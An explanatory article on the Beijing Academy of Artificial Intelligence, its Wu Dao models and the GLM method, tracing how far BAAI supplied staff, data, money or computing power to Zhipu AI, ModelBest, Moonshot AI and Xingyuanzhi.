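# The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the startups it helped create: Zhipu AI and others

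## What is BAAI, and what was the Wu Dao project?

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI, or Zhiyuan in Chinese) is a non-profit research institute that Beijing's science and technology commission and the city's Haidian District set up in November 2018. It became known abroad for Wu Dao, a project in 2020 and 2021 to build very large AI models. The second version had 1.75 trillion parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts), more than any other model at the time. Some of the people who worked on Wu Dao now lead well-known Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) lists Tang Jie, founder of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), and Yang Zhilin, chief executive of Moonshot AI, among the speakers at a Beijing summit. Whether BAAI "incubated" such companies depends on whether it supplied staff, money or computing power, or mainly a shared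 name for work that university groups were doing anyway.

### Founding, money and staff

BAAI opened on 14 November 2018 at a technology-transfer convention in Beijing, with the science minister and the mayor present. The city already had two institutes of the same new type, one for brain research and one for quantum information. BAAI's first dean was Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist from Peking University, as Deng (2018) reported in *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean of Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence*. In a later interview, summarised in Peking University's *Huang Tiejun* (2025), he described the task as doing what universities cannot do and companies are reluctant to, and called the incubation of AI companies a by-product.

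BAAI's early money came from the city. According to the Chinese news site Huanqiu, its science and technology commission gave BAAI 340 million yuan (about 51 million dollars at the time) over 2018 and 2019, while Haidian provided offices and helped with recruitment. City officials also hoped for national support. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023), a survey of 26 Chinese models, lists the Ministry of Science and Technology as a sponsor alongside the city's government and Party committee.

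Professors could keep their university posts and work part-time for BAAI as "BAAI Scholars". BAAI selected the scholars and let them choose their own technical direction and how to spend their grants. Xinhua's *Beijing to support 100 AI talents each year* (2019) put the payment at more than 500,000 yuan per scholar per year. BAAI had picked 69 scholars by the end of October 2019, when Huang told its annual conference that the institute would support individuals without affecting the rights of the universities, institutes and companies they belonged to. Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019) reported the speech. Three years after BAAI's founding, Beijing Daily counted 94 part-time scholars and more than 160 full-time staff.

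BAAI also ran joint laboratories with companies, the first with the computer-vision firm Megvii. It made the unusual promise that whichever institution carried out the work in these laboratories would own all the results, even where BAAI had paid for them. This rule for the joint laboratories does not settle who owned Wu Dao, which began a year and a half later.

This arrangement gave BAAI access to far more senior people than it could have hired, but less control over them. In April 2022 readers found more than ten plagiarised sections in a 200-page review of large models that BAAI had organised, with nearly a hundred co-authors. Ding and Xiao took this as a sign that BAAI might struggle to coordinate so many collaborators and check their work. The arrangement also means that models from the Wu Dao years often came from both BAAI and Tsinghua University, and papers from those years typically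 carry both names.

### Tang Jie and the answer to GPT-3

Tang Jie is the clearest example of someone who held posts at both Tsinghua and BAAI. He was a professor of computer science at Tsinghua, where his team had launched AMiner, a database of researchers, in 2006 and XLORE, a store of linked facts in Chinese and English, in 2013. By April 2019 he was also a vice-president of BAAI. He and colleagues founded Zhipu that June, and by October he was BAAI's deputy head for academic matters and ran its new centre for open data.

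OpenAI's announcement of GPT-3 in May 2020 prompted the Wu Dao project. GPT-3 was a language model with 175 billion parameters that could take on a new task after seeing a few examples, or none. It was of limited use in China because, as Zhang, Han and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *CPM*, 93 percent of the words in its training text were English, and OpenAI had not released the parameters. Tang told the podcast Eye on AI that he had wanted since 2018 to train a model on "all the data in the world" (transcribed in *Wudao 2.0 (Jan/2022)*, 2022). The project officially started in late September or early October 2020.

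CPM, the first result, appeared that December. It had 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on 100 gigabytes of Chinese text for two weeks, using 64 Nvidia V100 chips. By Ding and Xiao's figures, training GPT-3 had taken nearly five hundred times as much computation. CPM was good at choosing idioms, picking the right one from ten options 68.5 percent of the time with no training on the task. But on a Chinese reading test, after one worked example, it gave the exact answer to fewer than 4 percent of the questions.

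BAAI presented Wu Dao 1.0 in March 2021. Tang led the work, and more than 100 scientists took part, from Tsinghua, Peking University, Renmin University of China, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and elsewhere. Synced's *China's GPT-3?* (2021) describes four branches:

- Wen Yuan, for language, grew out of CPM. Liu Zhiyuan and Huang Minlie of Tsinghua were the corresponding authors of the CPM paper.
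- Wen Lan, for matching images with text, had 1 billion parameters and came from Renmin University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.
- Wen Hui, with 11.3 billion parameters, was the branch closest to Tang's own research. It introduced GLM, a training method in which the model fills in blanks that the trainers have cut into a text.
- Wen Su, for biology, learned from protein and gene data.

Publicity for Wu Dao was inconsistent from the start. Synced calls Wen Yuan, with 2.6 billion parameters, China's largest language model ever, but the same article says Wen Hui has more than four times as many parameters.

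Wu Dao 2.0 followed less than three months later, at BAAI's annual conference. Feng, in *US-China tech war*, says BAAI unveiled the model on Monday, 31 May 2021, while Du (2021), in *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI with a model of 1.75 trillion parameters*, and the Global Times give Tuesday, 1 June. At least one online encyclopedia wrongly dates it to 2022. The model had 1.75 trillion parameters, more than the previous record of 1.6 trillion, set about five months earlier by Google's Switch Transformer.

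The name Wu Dao covered a family of models. Ding and Xiao include new versions of Wen Yuan and Wen Lan, the image generator CogView, and M6, a joint project of Alibaba and Tsinghua. Much English-language coverage wrongly described a single system that could do everything from writing poems to folding proteins.

### Why 1.75 trillion was not ten times GPT-3

GPT-3 is a dense model: every word it processes passes through all of its parameters. The 1.75-trillion model used a mixture of experts, a design in which each input uses only some of them. He, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *FastMoE*, set out the mechanism. A layer of the model holds a pool of small networks, the experts, and one more small network, the gate. For an input x the gate gives every expert a score. The model then runs only the k experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, each weighted by its score:

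y = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x), over the k chosen experts

Here gᵢ(x) is the score of expert i and Eᵢ(x) is its output. The model doesn't run the other experts on that input, though they still take up memory.

For example, a hypothetical dense model with 10 billion parameters uses all of them on each word. A hypothetical sparse model has 2 billion parameters that it uses on every word, plus 98 experts of 1 billion each, and its gate picks one expert per word. The sparse model has 100 billion parameters in total, ten times as many as the dense one, but it uses only 3 billion on each word, less than a third as many as the dense model.

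*CPM-2* (Zhang, Gu et al., 2021) describes Wu Dao's second Wen Yuan model, which came in two versions, a dense model with 11 billion parameters and a mixture of experts with 198 billion. The larger version sends each word to one expert per layer, so it does roughly the same amount of computation per word as the smaller one. The team built it by copying the trained 11-billion-parameter model several times and then training it further. Copying increased the parameter count eighteenfold, but the model had learned nothing new at that point. When the team compared its work with mT5, a Google model with 13 billion parameters, it used the dense version, which had an overall score a little over 4 percent higher.

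The same calculation can't be done for the 1.75-trillion-parameter model, because BAAI never published the share of parameters in use at one time. If the share was one in ten, the model used 175 billion parameters to process each word, as many as GPT-3, but if it was one in a hundred, it used only 17.5 billion, a tenth as many.

The extra parameters could still help. He and colleagues trained a GPT-style model with 96 experts per layer and found that it did better than a dense model that needed the same computation. But Tang told Zeta Alpha in *FastMoE and Wu Dao 2.0* (2021) that a mixture of experts doesn't guarantee better performance, even with its additional parameters.

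FastMoE, the software that He's team wrote to train such models, was arguably the more solid achievement. Anyone could download it, and it worked on ordinary graphics chips with PyTorch, the toolkit most researchers already used, while Google's system ran only on Google's own chips and software. Yang Zhilin, then at the company Recurrent AI, was one of its authors. Tang called it a cornerstone of Wu Dao 2.0. BAAI advertised a 47-fold speed-up, but the comparison was with a naive program that handled words one at a time. In the FastMoE paper's test across several machines, which stopped at eight chips, going from two chips to eight raised the speed two and a half times. As late as January 2022, *DeepSpeed-MoE*, the paper on a rival system from Microsoft, noted that no results from large-scale training with FastMoE were available.

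### Data, demonstrations and outside tests

Accounts of the training data give the same total but different breakdowns. Feng reports 4.9 terabytes, including 1.2 terabytes each of Chinese and English text. Tang's figures in the podcast interview also add up to 4.9, with a little over 1.5 terabytes of Chinese, 1.4 of English and 2 of images. The text collection behind the second Wen Yuan had 2.3 terabytes of Chinese and only 0.3 of English, from encyclopedias, novels, news, reviews and scientific papers. *WuDaoMM* (2022) describes a set of 650 million pictures with matching text, thirteen times what the first Wen Lan had used.

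BAAI released part of this text collection. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) gives the size of the full collection as 3 terabytes and the public portion as 200 gigabytes, about 7 percent. Researchers still commonly use the public portion as a baseline for training Chinese models, and it has stayed in use longer than any of the Wu Dao models.

At the launch, BAAI showed Wu Dao writing essays and classical Chinese couplets, answering questions, captioning pictures and drawing them from descriptions. BAAI, Zhipu and the chatbot company XiaoIce had also built a virtual student, Hua Zhibing, who "enrolled" in Tsinghua's computer science department. Tsinghua University's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI* credits her with composing music and writing code. BAAI claimed the best results to date for Wu Dao on nine international benchmarks.

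The results that can be traced come from the smaller models. CogView, which beat OpenAI's DALL-E on a standard test of image generation, had 4 billion parameters. Ding and Xiao point out that no paper clearly describes the 1.75-trillion-parameter model, so its abilities are hard to judge. The team never tested it against GPT-3 because, Tang said, they could not get access to OpenAI's interface. Synced had reported in March that Wen Yuan matched GPT-3 on 20 Chinese tasks, but without that access it is unclear how anyone at BAAI could have measured GPT-3's performance.

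Model size was partly a goal in itself. In June 2021, according to Tang, the team also trained a model with 100 trillion parameters on a Sunway supercomputer, but stopped long before training was complete. "We just proved that we have the ability to do that," Tang said.

Outsiders could use some of Wu Dao. By Tang's account, the team had published more than 20 models, with code and online access for the smaller ones. When Ding and Xiao applied to use BAAI's Wu Dao platform in January 2023, they encountered no screening. BAAI found the largest model too expensive to host, and some of the code ran only on the supercomputer. Partner companies, of which Feng counted 22 at the launch, copied the model onto hard disks and took it away.

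## How did the GLM models pass from BAAI to Zhipu AI?

The GLM models passed to Zhipu with the people who built them, a group around Tang Jie who worked at Tsinghua throughout. Most of these researchers named BAAI as a second employer on their 2021 GLM paper. A year later, the affiliations on the next big GLM paper included Zhipu but not BAAI, and Zhipu supplied the computing power for the model. BAAI's clearest contribution to that model was a large collection of Chinese text.

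### A company older than Wu Dao

Zhipu's founders met at the Knowledge Engineering Group (KEG), Tang's laboratory at Tsinghua. According to the business magazine Caixin, Tang earned his doctorate there in 2006 and went on to work on AMiner, the database of researchers, which Zhipu now owns. Zhang Peng, the chief executive, joined KEG after a master's degree, and Liu Debing, the chairman, came to Tsinghua as an engineer in 2013. Zawya's *KNOWLEDGE ATLAS TECHNOLOGY JSC LTD*, a company profile, gives the date of incorporation as 11 June 2019. (Knowledge Atlas Technology is the name under which Zhipu listed its shares. Abroad it has called itself Z.ai since July 2025.)

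Zhipu was founded eleven months before OpenAI announced GPT-3 and more than a year before Wu Dao began, so a Tsinghua University article can't be right that Tang and his team created the company to develop Wu Dao's uses further. The same article also calls Zhipu a Tsinghua spin-off. Its description of Zhipu's purpose does roughly fit what the company became. Caixin reports that Zhipu committed fully to large models after GPT-3 and took part in Wu Dao 2.0, then switched to smaller GLM models because the giant one cost too much and took too long to train.

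BAAI was seven months old when Zhipu began, and Tang was already one of BAAI's vice-presidents, so the dates are consistent with the common claim that BAAI incubated Zhipu. But the founding team came from KEG, so the claim is wrong if it means that BAAI supplied the team. The known shareholdings also don't support the claim that BAAI provided money in return for ownership. Before Zhipu went public, five individuals, including Tang and Liu, and three firms acted together to control about 33 percent of the shares, and BAAI was not among them. etnet's *Company Information* lists Liu's holding as 20.82 percent on the day of the listing. BAAI did not control Zhipu, though it could still have held a smaller stake or had a contract with the company.

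### The 2021 method

BAAI's researchers did help develop the GLM method. At the time there were three main kinds of language model. BERT, from Google, predicted missing words from the text on both sides, which suited it to understanding text but not to writing it. GPT predicted each word from the words before it, so it wrote well but could not use anything that came later in a sentence. T5, also from Google, had one part for reading text and another for writing it, and needed more parameters to perform as well. *GLM* (Du, Qian and colleagues, 2021) proposed a single model that could both understand and write text.

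Training works like this:

1. Choose random stretches of text, called spans, with an average length of three tokens (words or pieces of words). Continue until the spans make up at least 15 percent of the text.
2. Replace each span with a single blank, however long the span was.
3. Shuffle the order of the removed spans.
4. Have the model regenerate the spans one after another, each from left to right. It can see all of the text that remains, on both sides of every blank, and whatever it has regenerated so far.
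5. Give every token two position numbers. The outer number is the place of the token, or of the blank it belongs to, in the shortened text. The inner number is 0 for tokens that were never removed and counts up from 1 inside a regenerated span.

The paper's own example has six tokens, x₁ to x₆. Removing x₃ and the pair x₅x₆ leaves the shortened text A:

A = x₁ x₂ ▢ x₄ ▢

The shuffle happens to put x₅x₆ ahead of x₃, and the model then makes three predictions:

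| Token to predict | What the model can see | Outer and inner position |
|---|---|---|
| x₅ | A | 5, 1 |
| x₆ | A and x₅ | 5, 2 |
| x₃ | A, x₅ and x₆ | 3, 1 |

The model must also predict where each span ends, because a single blank doesn't show the span's length. This matters in practice because nobody knows in advance how long an answer will be. BERT needs one blank for every missing token, so users have to specify the length or try several.

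Leaving out the end markers, the probability of regenerating the example correctly is p(x₅ | A) × p(x₆ | A, x₅) × p(x₃ | A, x₅, x₆). If the model gave the right tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, the product would be 0.1, and training would adjust the parameters to push it up. In general, for m spans s₁ to sₘ in a random order z, training looks for the parameters θ that maximise

E_z [ Σᵢ log p_θ(s_z(i) | A, s_z(1), …, s_z(i−1)) ]

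where i runs from 1 to m and E_z is the average over all possible orders. The probability of a whole span is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

GLM behaves much like BERT when the blanks are short. When one blank covers the whole text, no text is left in A, and the formula reduces to predicting each token from the ones before it, which is how GPT learns. Du and colleagues trained a single model for both purposes by mixing short blanks with long ones that covered between half and all of a text.

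They compared GLM with BERT on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, after training both on the same English books and Wikipedia articles. At base size (110 million parameters) GLM averaged 70.7 and BERT 66.1. At large size (340 million) the scores were 77.0 and 72.0. GLM answered by filling in blanks, as it had in training. To judge a review, for example, it completed "It's really ▢" with "good" or "bad". BERT used an ordinary classifier, so the gap of about five points combines the effects of the training method and the form of the answer.

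GLM's lead was smaller against RoBERTa, a better-trained version of BERT. When the team trained GLM on the same data as RoBERTa, GLM scored 82.9 and RoBERTa 81.5, although the team had the resources for only half as many training steps. Training the large model to write long texts as well lowered its score to 75.7, more than a point below the version that only filled short blanks.

Five of the seven authors, including Tang, list both Tsinghua and BAAI as affiliations. The other two are Yujie Qian of MIT and Yang Zhilin, who lists Tsinghua and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Nobody lists Zhipu, though the company already existed, and the code was posted on a Tsinghua group's GitHub page. Zhipu nonetheless says it launched the GLM framework in 2021 and calls it proprietary. Going by the author list, GLM was a Tsinghua and BAAI invention. But since the method and code were public, Zhipu would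 not have needed BAAI's permission to build on the idea, unless someone had patented it.

### Who paid for GLM-130B

The largest model in the 2021 paper had 515 million parameters. In December 2021, KEG decided at a brainstorming meeting to build one about 250 times as big. It was to be bilingual, open for anyone to download, and dense like GPT-3.

Wu Dao 2.0 had not been a dense model, and Tsinghua KEG's August 2022 description of the project suggests why the new model was. Wu Dao 2.0 had started as a dense model with 4.8 billion parameters, which the team extended with 480 experts to reach 1.75 trillion. KEG acknowledges that models extended this way do not perform as well as dense models of the same total size. If one expert per layer worked on each word, and each expert was the size of the part it replaced, Wu Dao 2.0 used about 4.8 billion parameters at a time, roughly a thirty-sixth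 as many as GPT-3.

KEG writes that no organisation was willing to pay for such a large project and let the result be freely available. It does not say whether it asked BAAI. An unnamed sponsor lent a few chips for tests in January 2022, but hardware failed at random and training runs collapsed. By March the team was still short of computing power and was adapting its code to whatever machines it could try, including ones with chips from Huawei, Hygon, Sunway and Nvidia.

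Zhipu offered its help on 26 April. Training started on 6 May on 96 servers, each with eight Nvidia A100 chips (GPUs), and ended on 3 July, 58 days later. That allows an estimate of the size of the gift:

96 × 8 × 58 × 24 ≈ 1.07 million GPU-hours

CPM, BAAI and Tsinghua's first large Chinese model, had used about a fiftieth as many GPU-hours, on slower chips. At an assumed price of one dollar per GPU-hour, Zhipu's gift was worth a little over a million dollars, about an eighth of the company's 2022 revenue of 57.4 million yuan.

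The amount of calculation follows from a common rule of thumb, that training takes about six operations per parameter for every token. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *GLM-130B*, report 130 billion parameters and 400 billion tokens:

6 × 130 billion × 400 billion ≈ 3.1 × 10²³ operations

The same calculation gives almost exactly the same figure for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The hardware figures provide a check on the GLM estimate. An A100 chip can do at most 312 trillion operations a second, and the team measured useful work at 32.5 percent of that maximum. At that rate, the 768 chips would have done about 3.9 × 10²³ operations in 58 days without a break. The GLM model needed only four-fifths of that, and the repeated hardware failures the team describes could account for much of the rest.

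Two years after GPT-3, a university group backed by a friendly company could match OpenAI's spending on computation and get similar results. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, GLM-130B scored 44.8 percent, 0.9 points more than GPT-3. Its lead was larger at predicting the last word of an English passage, 80.2 percent to 76.2, a task that suits a model trained to fill in blanks. When the team restricted it to processing text from left to right, it did about as well as GPT-3. In Chinese, it beat Baidu's ERNIE Titan 3.0, a model twice its size, by 24 percent on one set of seven tasks. About 5 percent of its training tokens came from 74 instruction datasets, which may explain part of its lead over models trained without such data.

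The team also designed the model with openness in mind. At two bytes per parameter, its 130 billion parameters take up 260 gigabytes, which fits in the 320 gigabytes of memory on a single A100 server. The team later compressed the parameters to half a byte each with almost no loss in performance, so the model could run on four gaming graphics cards.

GLM-130B has 18 authors. Three, including Zhang Peng, list Zhipu as an affiliation, and three students, including the two lead authors, did part of the work as interns at the company. Tang, Du, Xiao Liu and Ming Ding are on both GLM papers. All four listed BAAI in 2021, but none did in 2022. Tang was still at BAAI that August, according to KEG's web page, which gives his affiliation as "Tsinghua KEG & BAAI". But GLM-130B credits the work to three Tsinghua laboratories and Zhipu, without mentioning BAAI. KEG also thanks a national science fund.

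KEG more or less describes this as a company rescuing a university project, but Tang led the project and had co-founded the company that sponsored it. In Caixin's account, Zhipu itself decided in late 2021 to return to models with more than 100 billion parameters, and bought used chips from game developers to save money. Zhipu also counts GLM-130B as its own first model of that size. Both accounts can be true because the same people had two employers, and it would be hard to give an exact date for GLM's transfer.

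### The Wu Dao text

BAAI's contribution to GLM-130B was training data. The Chinese text totaled 1.25 terabytes, of which 1 terabyte came from BAAI's Wu Dao text collection. The team gathered the other 250 gigabytes from web forums, encyclopedias and question-and-answer sites. The English text came from the Pile, a public collection. About 200 billion of the 400 billion training tokens were Chinese. If the team drew on its Chinese sources in proportion to their size, Wu Dao supplied about 160 billion tokens, or 40 percent of the total.

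The GLM-130B team used five times the 200 gigabytes that BAAI had released publicly, which suggests that it had access to text that outsiders could not download. Tang, Du, Liu and Ding had all helped compile the collection, so the team was well placed to get that access. There is better evidence for this support than for any other kind that might be called incubation. But the recipient was a Tsinghua research project that Zhipu sponsored, and the paper does not show that Zhipu had any right to use the full collection in its commercial products.

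### What is left of the method, and Zhipu in 2026

GLM-130B already differed somewhat from the 2021 design. Only 30 percent of its blank-filling examples used short blanks. In the rest, the team kept the beginning of a text and blanked out everything after it, which is close to what GPT does. The team also replaced the learned tables of position numbers with rotary encoding, a newer technique that marks a token's place by rotating the numbers that represent it. GLM-4.5, from July 2025, keeps the name but drops most of the original method. It writes from left to right like its competitors, and it is a mixture of experts with 355 billion parameters, which makes its structure closer to that of Wu Dao 2.0 than to that of GLM-130B.

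Zhipu spent 2.2 billion yuan on research and development in 2024, more than six times what Beijing's science commission gave BAAI over its first two years. Its revenue that year was only 312 million yuan, and it lost almost 3 billion.

Zhipu went public in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, before any other company whose main business is large language models. Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025) reports that the company offered 37.42 million new shares at HK$116.20 each, which valued it at HK$51.8 billion (US$6.7 billion). Cyberport, the Hong Kong technology park where Zhipu has an office, said in its statement *數碼港企業智譜港交所上市成「全球大模型第一股」市值破 528 億* (2026) that the sale raised HK$4.3 billion, 70 percent of which was to go into developing models.

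New models followed quickly, with GLM-5 in February, GLM-5.1 in March, GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August. GLM-5.2 can take in a million tokens at once, five times as many as GLM-5.1. *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release* (Feng, 2026) reports that it ranked second in the world on a leaderboard for building web pages, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. GLM-5.3 has the same 743-billion-parameter base with better training on top. In September, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity.

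On 22 June the company was worth more than HK$1 trillion (US$128 billion), about nineteen times its value at the offer price. By late August its value had fallen to around US$62 billion, less than half the June peak. Sales have grown from a low base. According to Caixin, income from customers who use the models online was running at 1.7 billion yuan a year in March, sixty times the rate a year earlier.

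Zhipu keeps raising money to pay for computing power. In June it announced plans for a second listing in Shanghai to raise 15 billion yuan (US$2.2 billion), according to Caixin's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026). In September it completed a financing of about US$5 billion, with some US$2 billion from new shares and US$3 billion from bonds that holders can convert into shares. TechNode's *Z.ai completes around US$5 billion financing for next-generation GLM models* (2026) lists new GLM models, training systems and computing infrastructure among the planned uses.

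## Which other startups came out of BAAI, and what did it give them?

贝壳财经, the business desk of the newspaper Beijing News, says in a June 2026 video that BAAI incubated Zhipu, ModelBest and Kimi, the chatbot of Moonshot AI. The video, *为什么智源是中国AI的黄埔军校* (2026), likens BAAI to the Whampoa Academy, the military school whose graduates fought on both sides of China's civil war.

The evidence is better for Xingyuanzhi, a younger company that makes software for robots. BAAI launched it and still works closely with it, but the researchers who started ModelBest and Moonshot AI had worked on Wu Dao while holding jobs elsewhere.

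| Company | Start | Link to BAAI | What BAAI supplied | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xingyuanzhi | August 2025 | BAAI launched it; founder Liu Dong came from JD.com | Technical staff, robot data, a joint laboratory, possibly money | 1 billion yuan raised in ten months |
| ModelBest | August 2022 | Co-founder Liu Zhiyuan led language models for Wu Dao | Support for Liu's open-source software group | Private company, known for small models |
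| Moonshot AI | March 2023 | Founder Yang Zhilin took part in Wu Dao | Work on a large shared project | Valued at US$50 billion, preparing to list in Hong Kong |

### Xingyuanzhi

Xingyuanzhi also goes by the English names XYZ Embodied AI and Xingyuan Intelligence. Its company entry at Hannover Messe, a German industrial trade fair, gives 1 August 2025 as the founding date and says that BAAI created the company. According to the entry, the technical leaders come from BAAI and Peking University, and the managers in charge of sales come from the self-driving and robotics industries.

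Liu Dong, the founder and chief executive, is one of those managers. He used to run the self-driving business of the online retailer JD.com, according to TMTPost's interview *独家对话星源智刘东* (August 2026). Sun Zhenguo, the co-chief executive, has the closest personal link to BAAI. DoNews' *星源智推出世界模型ω-EVA，具身大脑再升级* (2026) reports that he also heads a BAAI research centre that works on the same kind of model that Xingyuanzhi sells. Tang Jie was in a similar position in 2019, when he was a BAAI vice-president and had a company of his own.

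Xingyuanzhi sells robot makers a "brain", made up of a model that plans a robot's actions and a small computer on the robot that runs the model. It doesn't build robots. Liu expects most robot makers to buy this part from a supplier, as many carmakers buy self-driving systems from Huawei. He told TMTPost that 70 percent of robot companies use Xingyuanzhi's system. Gasgoo's *1 Billion Yuan in 10 Months, XYZ Embodied AI Completes Pre-A Financing* makes a narrower claim, that over 70 percent of the leading companies are customers. A company could be a customer after buying only a few units, so neither figure shows Xingyuanzhi's market share.

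At BAAI's annual conference in June 2026, the company presented ω-EVA, a world model, meaning that it predicts how a robot's surroundings will change. The model proposes an action, predicts the result, and corrects the action if the result would be bad, such as a collision, before the robot moves. There, a robot solved a sliding-block puzzle that visitors had scrambled. The puzzle is a reasonable test of the idea because every move changes which moves are possible next. Liu says a version with 1.2 billion parameters beat an unnamed model with 8 billion on a standard test.

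The company's often-quoted funding of 1 billion yuan (nearly US$150 million) is the total from three rounds. TMTPost lists 200 million yuan in September 2025 and more than 100 million that December, so the June 2026 round raised less than 700 million. By August, Liu was about to close another round and planned one more for around the end of the year.

It is less clear whether any of this money came from BAAI. GMT8 Press' short news item *Xingyuan Intelligence has completed a new round of financing* (2026) calls BAAI an existing shareholder that invested again in June, but it is a rough translation that gets BAAI's name wrong. Gasgoo says that an investment firm, Yuansheng Ventures, put in more money and that BAAI "continued its heavy support", which could mean staff or technology rather than money. If BAAI does own shares, it has a more direct stake in Xingyuanzhi than anyone has shown it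 to have in Zhipu.

BAAI also helped Xingyuanzhi with data. According to 日照新闻网's *具身大脑赛道* (2026), the team gathered about 200,000 recordings from real robots of more than 20 brands during its "BAAI training phase", which suggests the team was working inside BAAI before the company existed. The article promotes Xingyuanzhi as an investment, so the number may be too high. Even so, the data would be valuable, because recordings from real robots are expensive to make, and a company that wants its software to run on any robot needs recordings from many kinds. The company's main product, RoboBrain Pro, also shares its name with BAAI's own robot models. The terms on which Xingyuanzhi uses the name and the data are not public.

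Computing power seems to have mattered less. The same article says ω-EVA was trained on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, while GLM-130B had needed 768 chips of the previous generation. A startup with 300 million yuan from its first two funding rounds could rent 16 chips without help from a public institute.

BAAI has continued to support Xingyuanzhi since its launch. In June 2026 the two set up a joint laboratory for world models, with both contributing staff and technology. That month Beijing's science commission approved a city "key laboratory" in the same field. Yicai's *全球首个具身交互世界模型重点实验室获批* (2026) reports that Xingyuanzhi leads it, with Liu Dong as director and BAAI and ModelBest as partners.

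Liu likes to say that Zhipu and Xingyuanzhi pursue two different dreams of BAAI's, human-level AI in the digital world and in the physical one. He has a commercial reason to compare his company to Zhipu, and TMTPost partly credits BAAI's backing for the speed of Xingyuanzhi's fundraising. But Zhipu's founding team came from a university laboratory, while BAAI itself supplied part of Xingyuanzhi's team.

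### ModelBest

Liu Zhiyuan, a professor at Tsinghua, led the development of CPM and CPM-2, the language models of Wu Dao's Wen Yuan branch. He co-founded ModelBest in August 2022 and is its chief scientist, according to *Zhiyuan Liu (刘知远)* in LabIndex, a directory of researchers. The founding came a little over a year after Wu Dao 2.0 and before ChatGPT existed.

BAAI's best-documented contribution is its support for OpenBMB, a group that writes free software for training, adapting and running models with more than 10 billion parameters. According to OpenBMB's *About Us* page, BAAI and Tsinghua founded and supported the group. The page lists Liu as manager, and the members include Zhang Zhengyan and Han Xu, the first two names on the CPM paper. OpenBMB's GitHub page lists ModelBest instead of BAAI as a founder, alongside Tsinghua's language-processing laboratory.

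ModelBest started with a team that had already built large models and the tools for them, partly with BAAI's support. Competitors could also use the tools for free, so ModelBest's lasting advantage was probably its team's experience. Wikipedia's *ModelBest* credits the Tsinghua laboratory with incubating the company and doesn't mention BAAI in its summary of the company's origins.

ModelBest has since moved away from Wu Dao's emphasis on size. Liu's team built a model with 198 billion parameters for BAAI, but ModelBest is best known for MiniCPM, a family of models with 2 to 4 billion parameters that can run on a phone. The company remains private. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's Hardcore Innovation Power Shines on Global AI Stage* (2026) reports that it took part in the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. The new robotics laboratory gives ModelBest a current tie to BAAI,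 but the tie is a partnership that came four years after the company began.

### Moonshot AI

Moonshot AI is the most valuable of the three companies and has the weakest link to BAAI. Yang Zhilin joined Tang Jie's laboratory as a Tsinghua undergraduate, years before BAAI existed. He then took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and co-founded Recurrent AI, according to Caixin Global's *In Profile* (2026).

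Sources disagree about what Yang did at BAAI. Caixin Global says only that he participated in Wu Dao. *Yang Zhilin*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, says he led a team at BAAI in 2021, and Tech Buzz China's *YANG Zhilin (杨植麟)* (2026) includes BAAI among his former affiliations. His papers from 2021 are better evidence, because authors stated their own employers on them. Yang named employers other than BAAI on the FastMoE paper and on the GLM paper, for which he was a corresponding author. He could still have led a Wu Dao team without being on BAAI's staff.

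Yang also worked on another large model in 2021, Pangu, which Recurrent AI developed with Huawei's cloud business. Its makers presented it as the first Chinese language model with 100 billion parameters. Yang's learning to train large models on Wu Dao is therefore not enough to count BAAI as Moonshot's incubator, since Huawei would then count as one too.

In early 2023, Yang and Zhang Yutao, his Tsinghua classmate and fellow co-founder of Recurrent AI, left that company to start Moonshot. Zhou Xinyu, the guitarist in Yang's student rock band, joined them as a co-founder. Recurrent AI received a share of the new company. Five Recurrent AI investors later filed for arbitration in Hong Kong, alleging that Yang and Zhang had begun raising money for Moonshot before getting the necessary permission. Moonshot therefore grew partly out of Recurrent AI, but there is no sign that BAAI gave it money,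 staff, data or computing power.

Investors including Tencent and Alibaba put more than US$1.3 billion into Moonshot in 2024. In 2026 its valuation rose from about US$8 billion to US$50 billion in roughly six months, and it is preparing to list in Hong Kong. Yang owns about 51.8 percent of its Chinese entity. Kimi K3, which the company released on 16 July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about a trillion more than Wu Dao 2.0. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) describes it as the largest open model in the world.

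### Did the companies come from Tsinghua instead?

Tsinghua University is an older common source of Zhipu, ModelBest and Moonshot than BAAI. Their founders all studied or taught there, and Huxiu's *北大AI产业化路径* (2026) presents the three companies as Tsinghua startups. According to the article, Tsinghua turns laboratory results directly into companies, and Tsinghua-related entities hold Zhipu shares worth about HK$38 billion. That would be very roughly 4 to 8 percent of the company, depending on the share price used.

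In the speech that ChinaTalk translated, Tang said that he and his colleagues founded Zhipu in 2019 to commercialise Tsinghua research, with strong support from the university. He also said that his laboratory paused its two most successful lines of research that year to work on large models. If he remembers the date correctly, this was before GPT-3 and Wu Dao. Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026) also traces Zhipu to the Tsinghua laboratory, even though the city created BAAI and has good reason to promote it.

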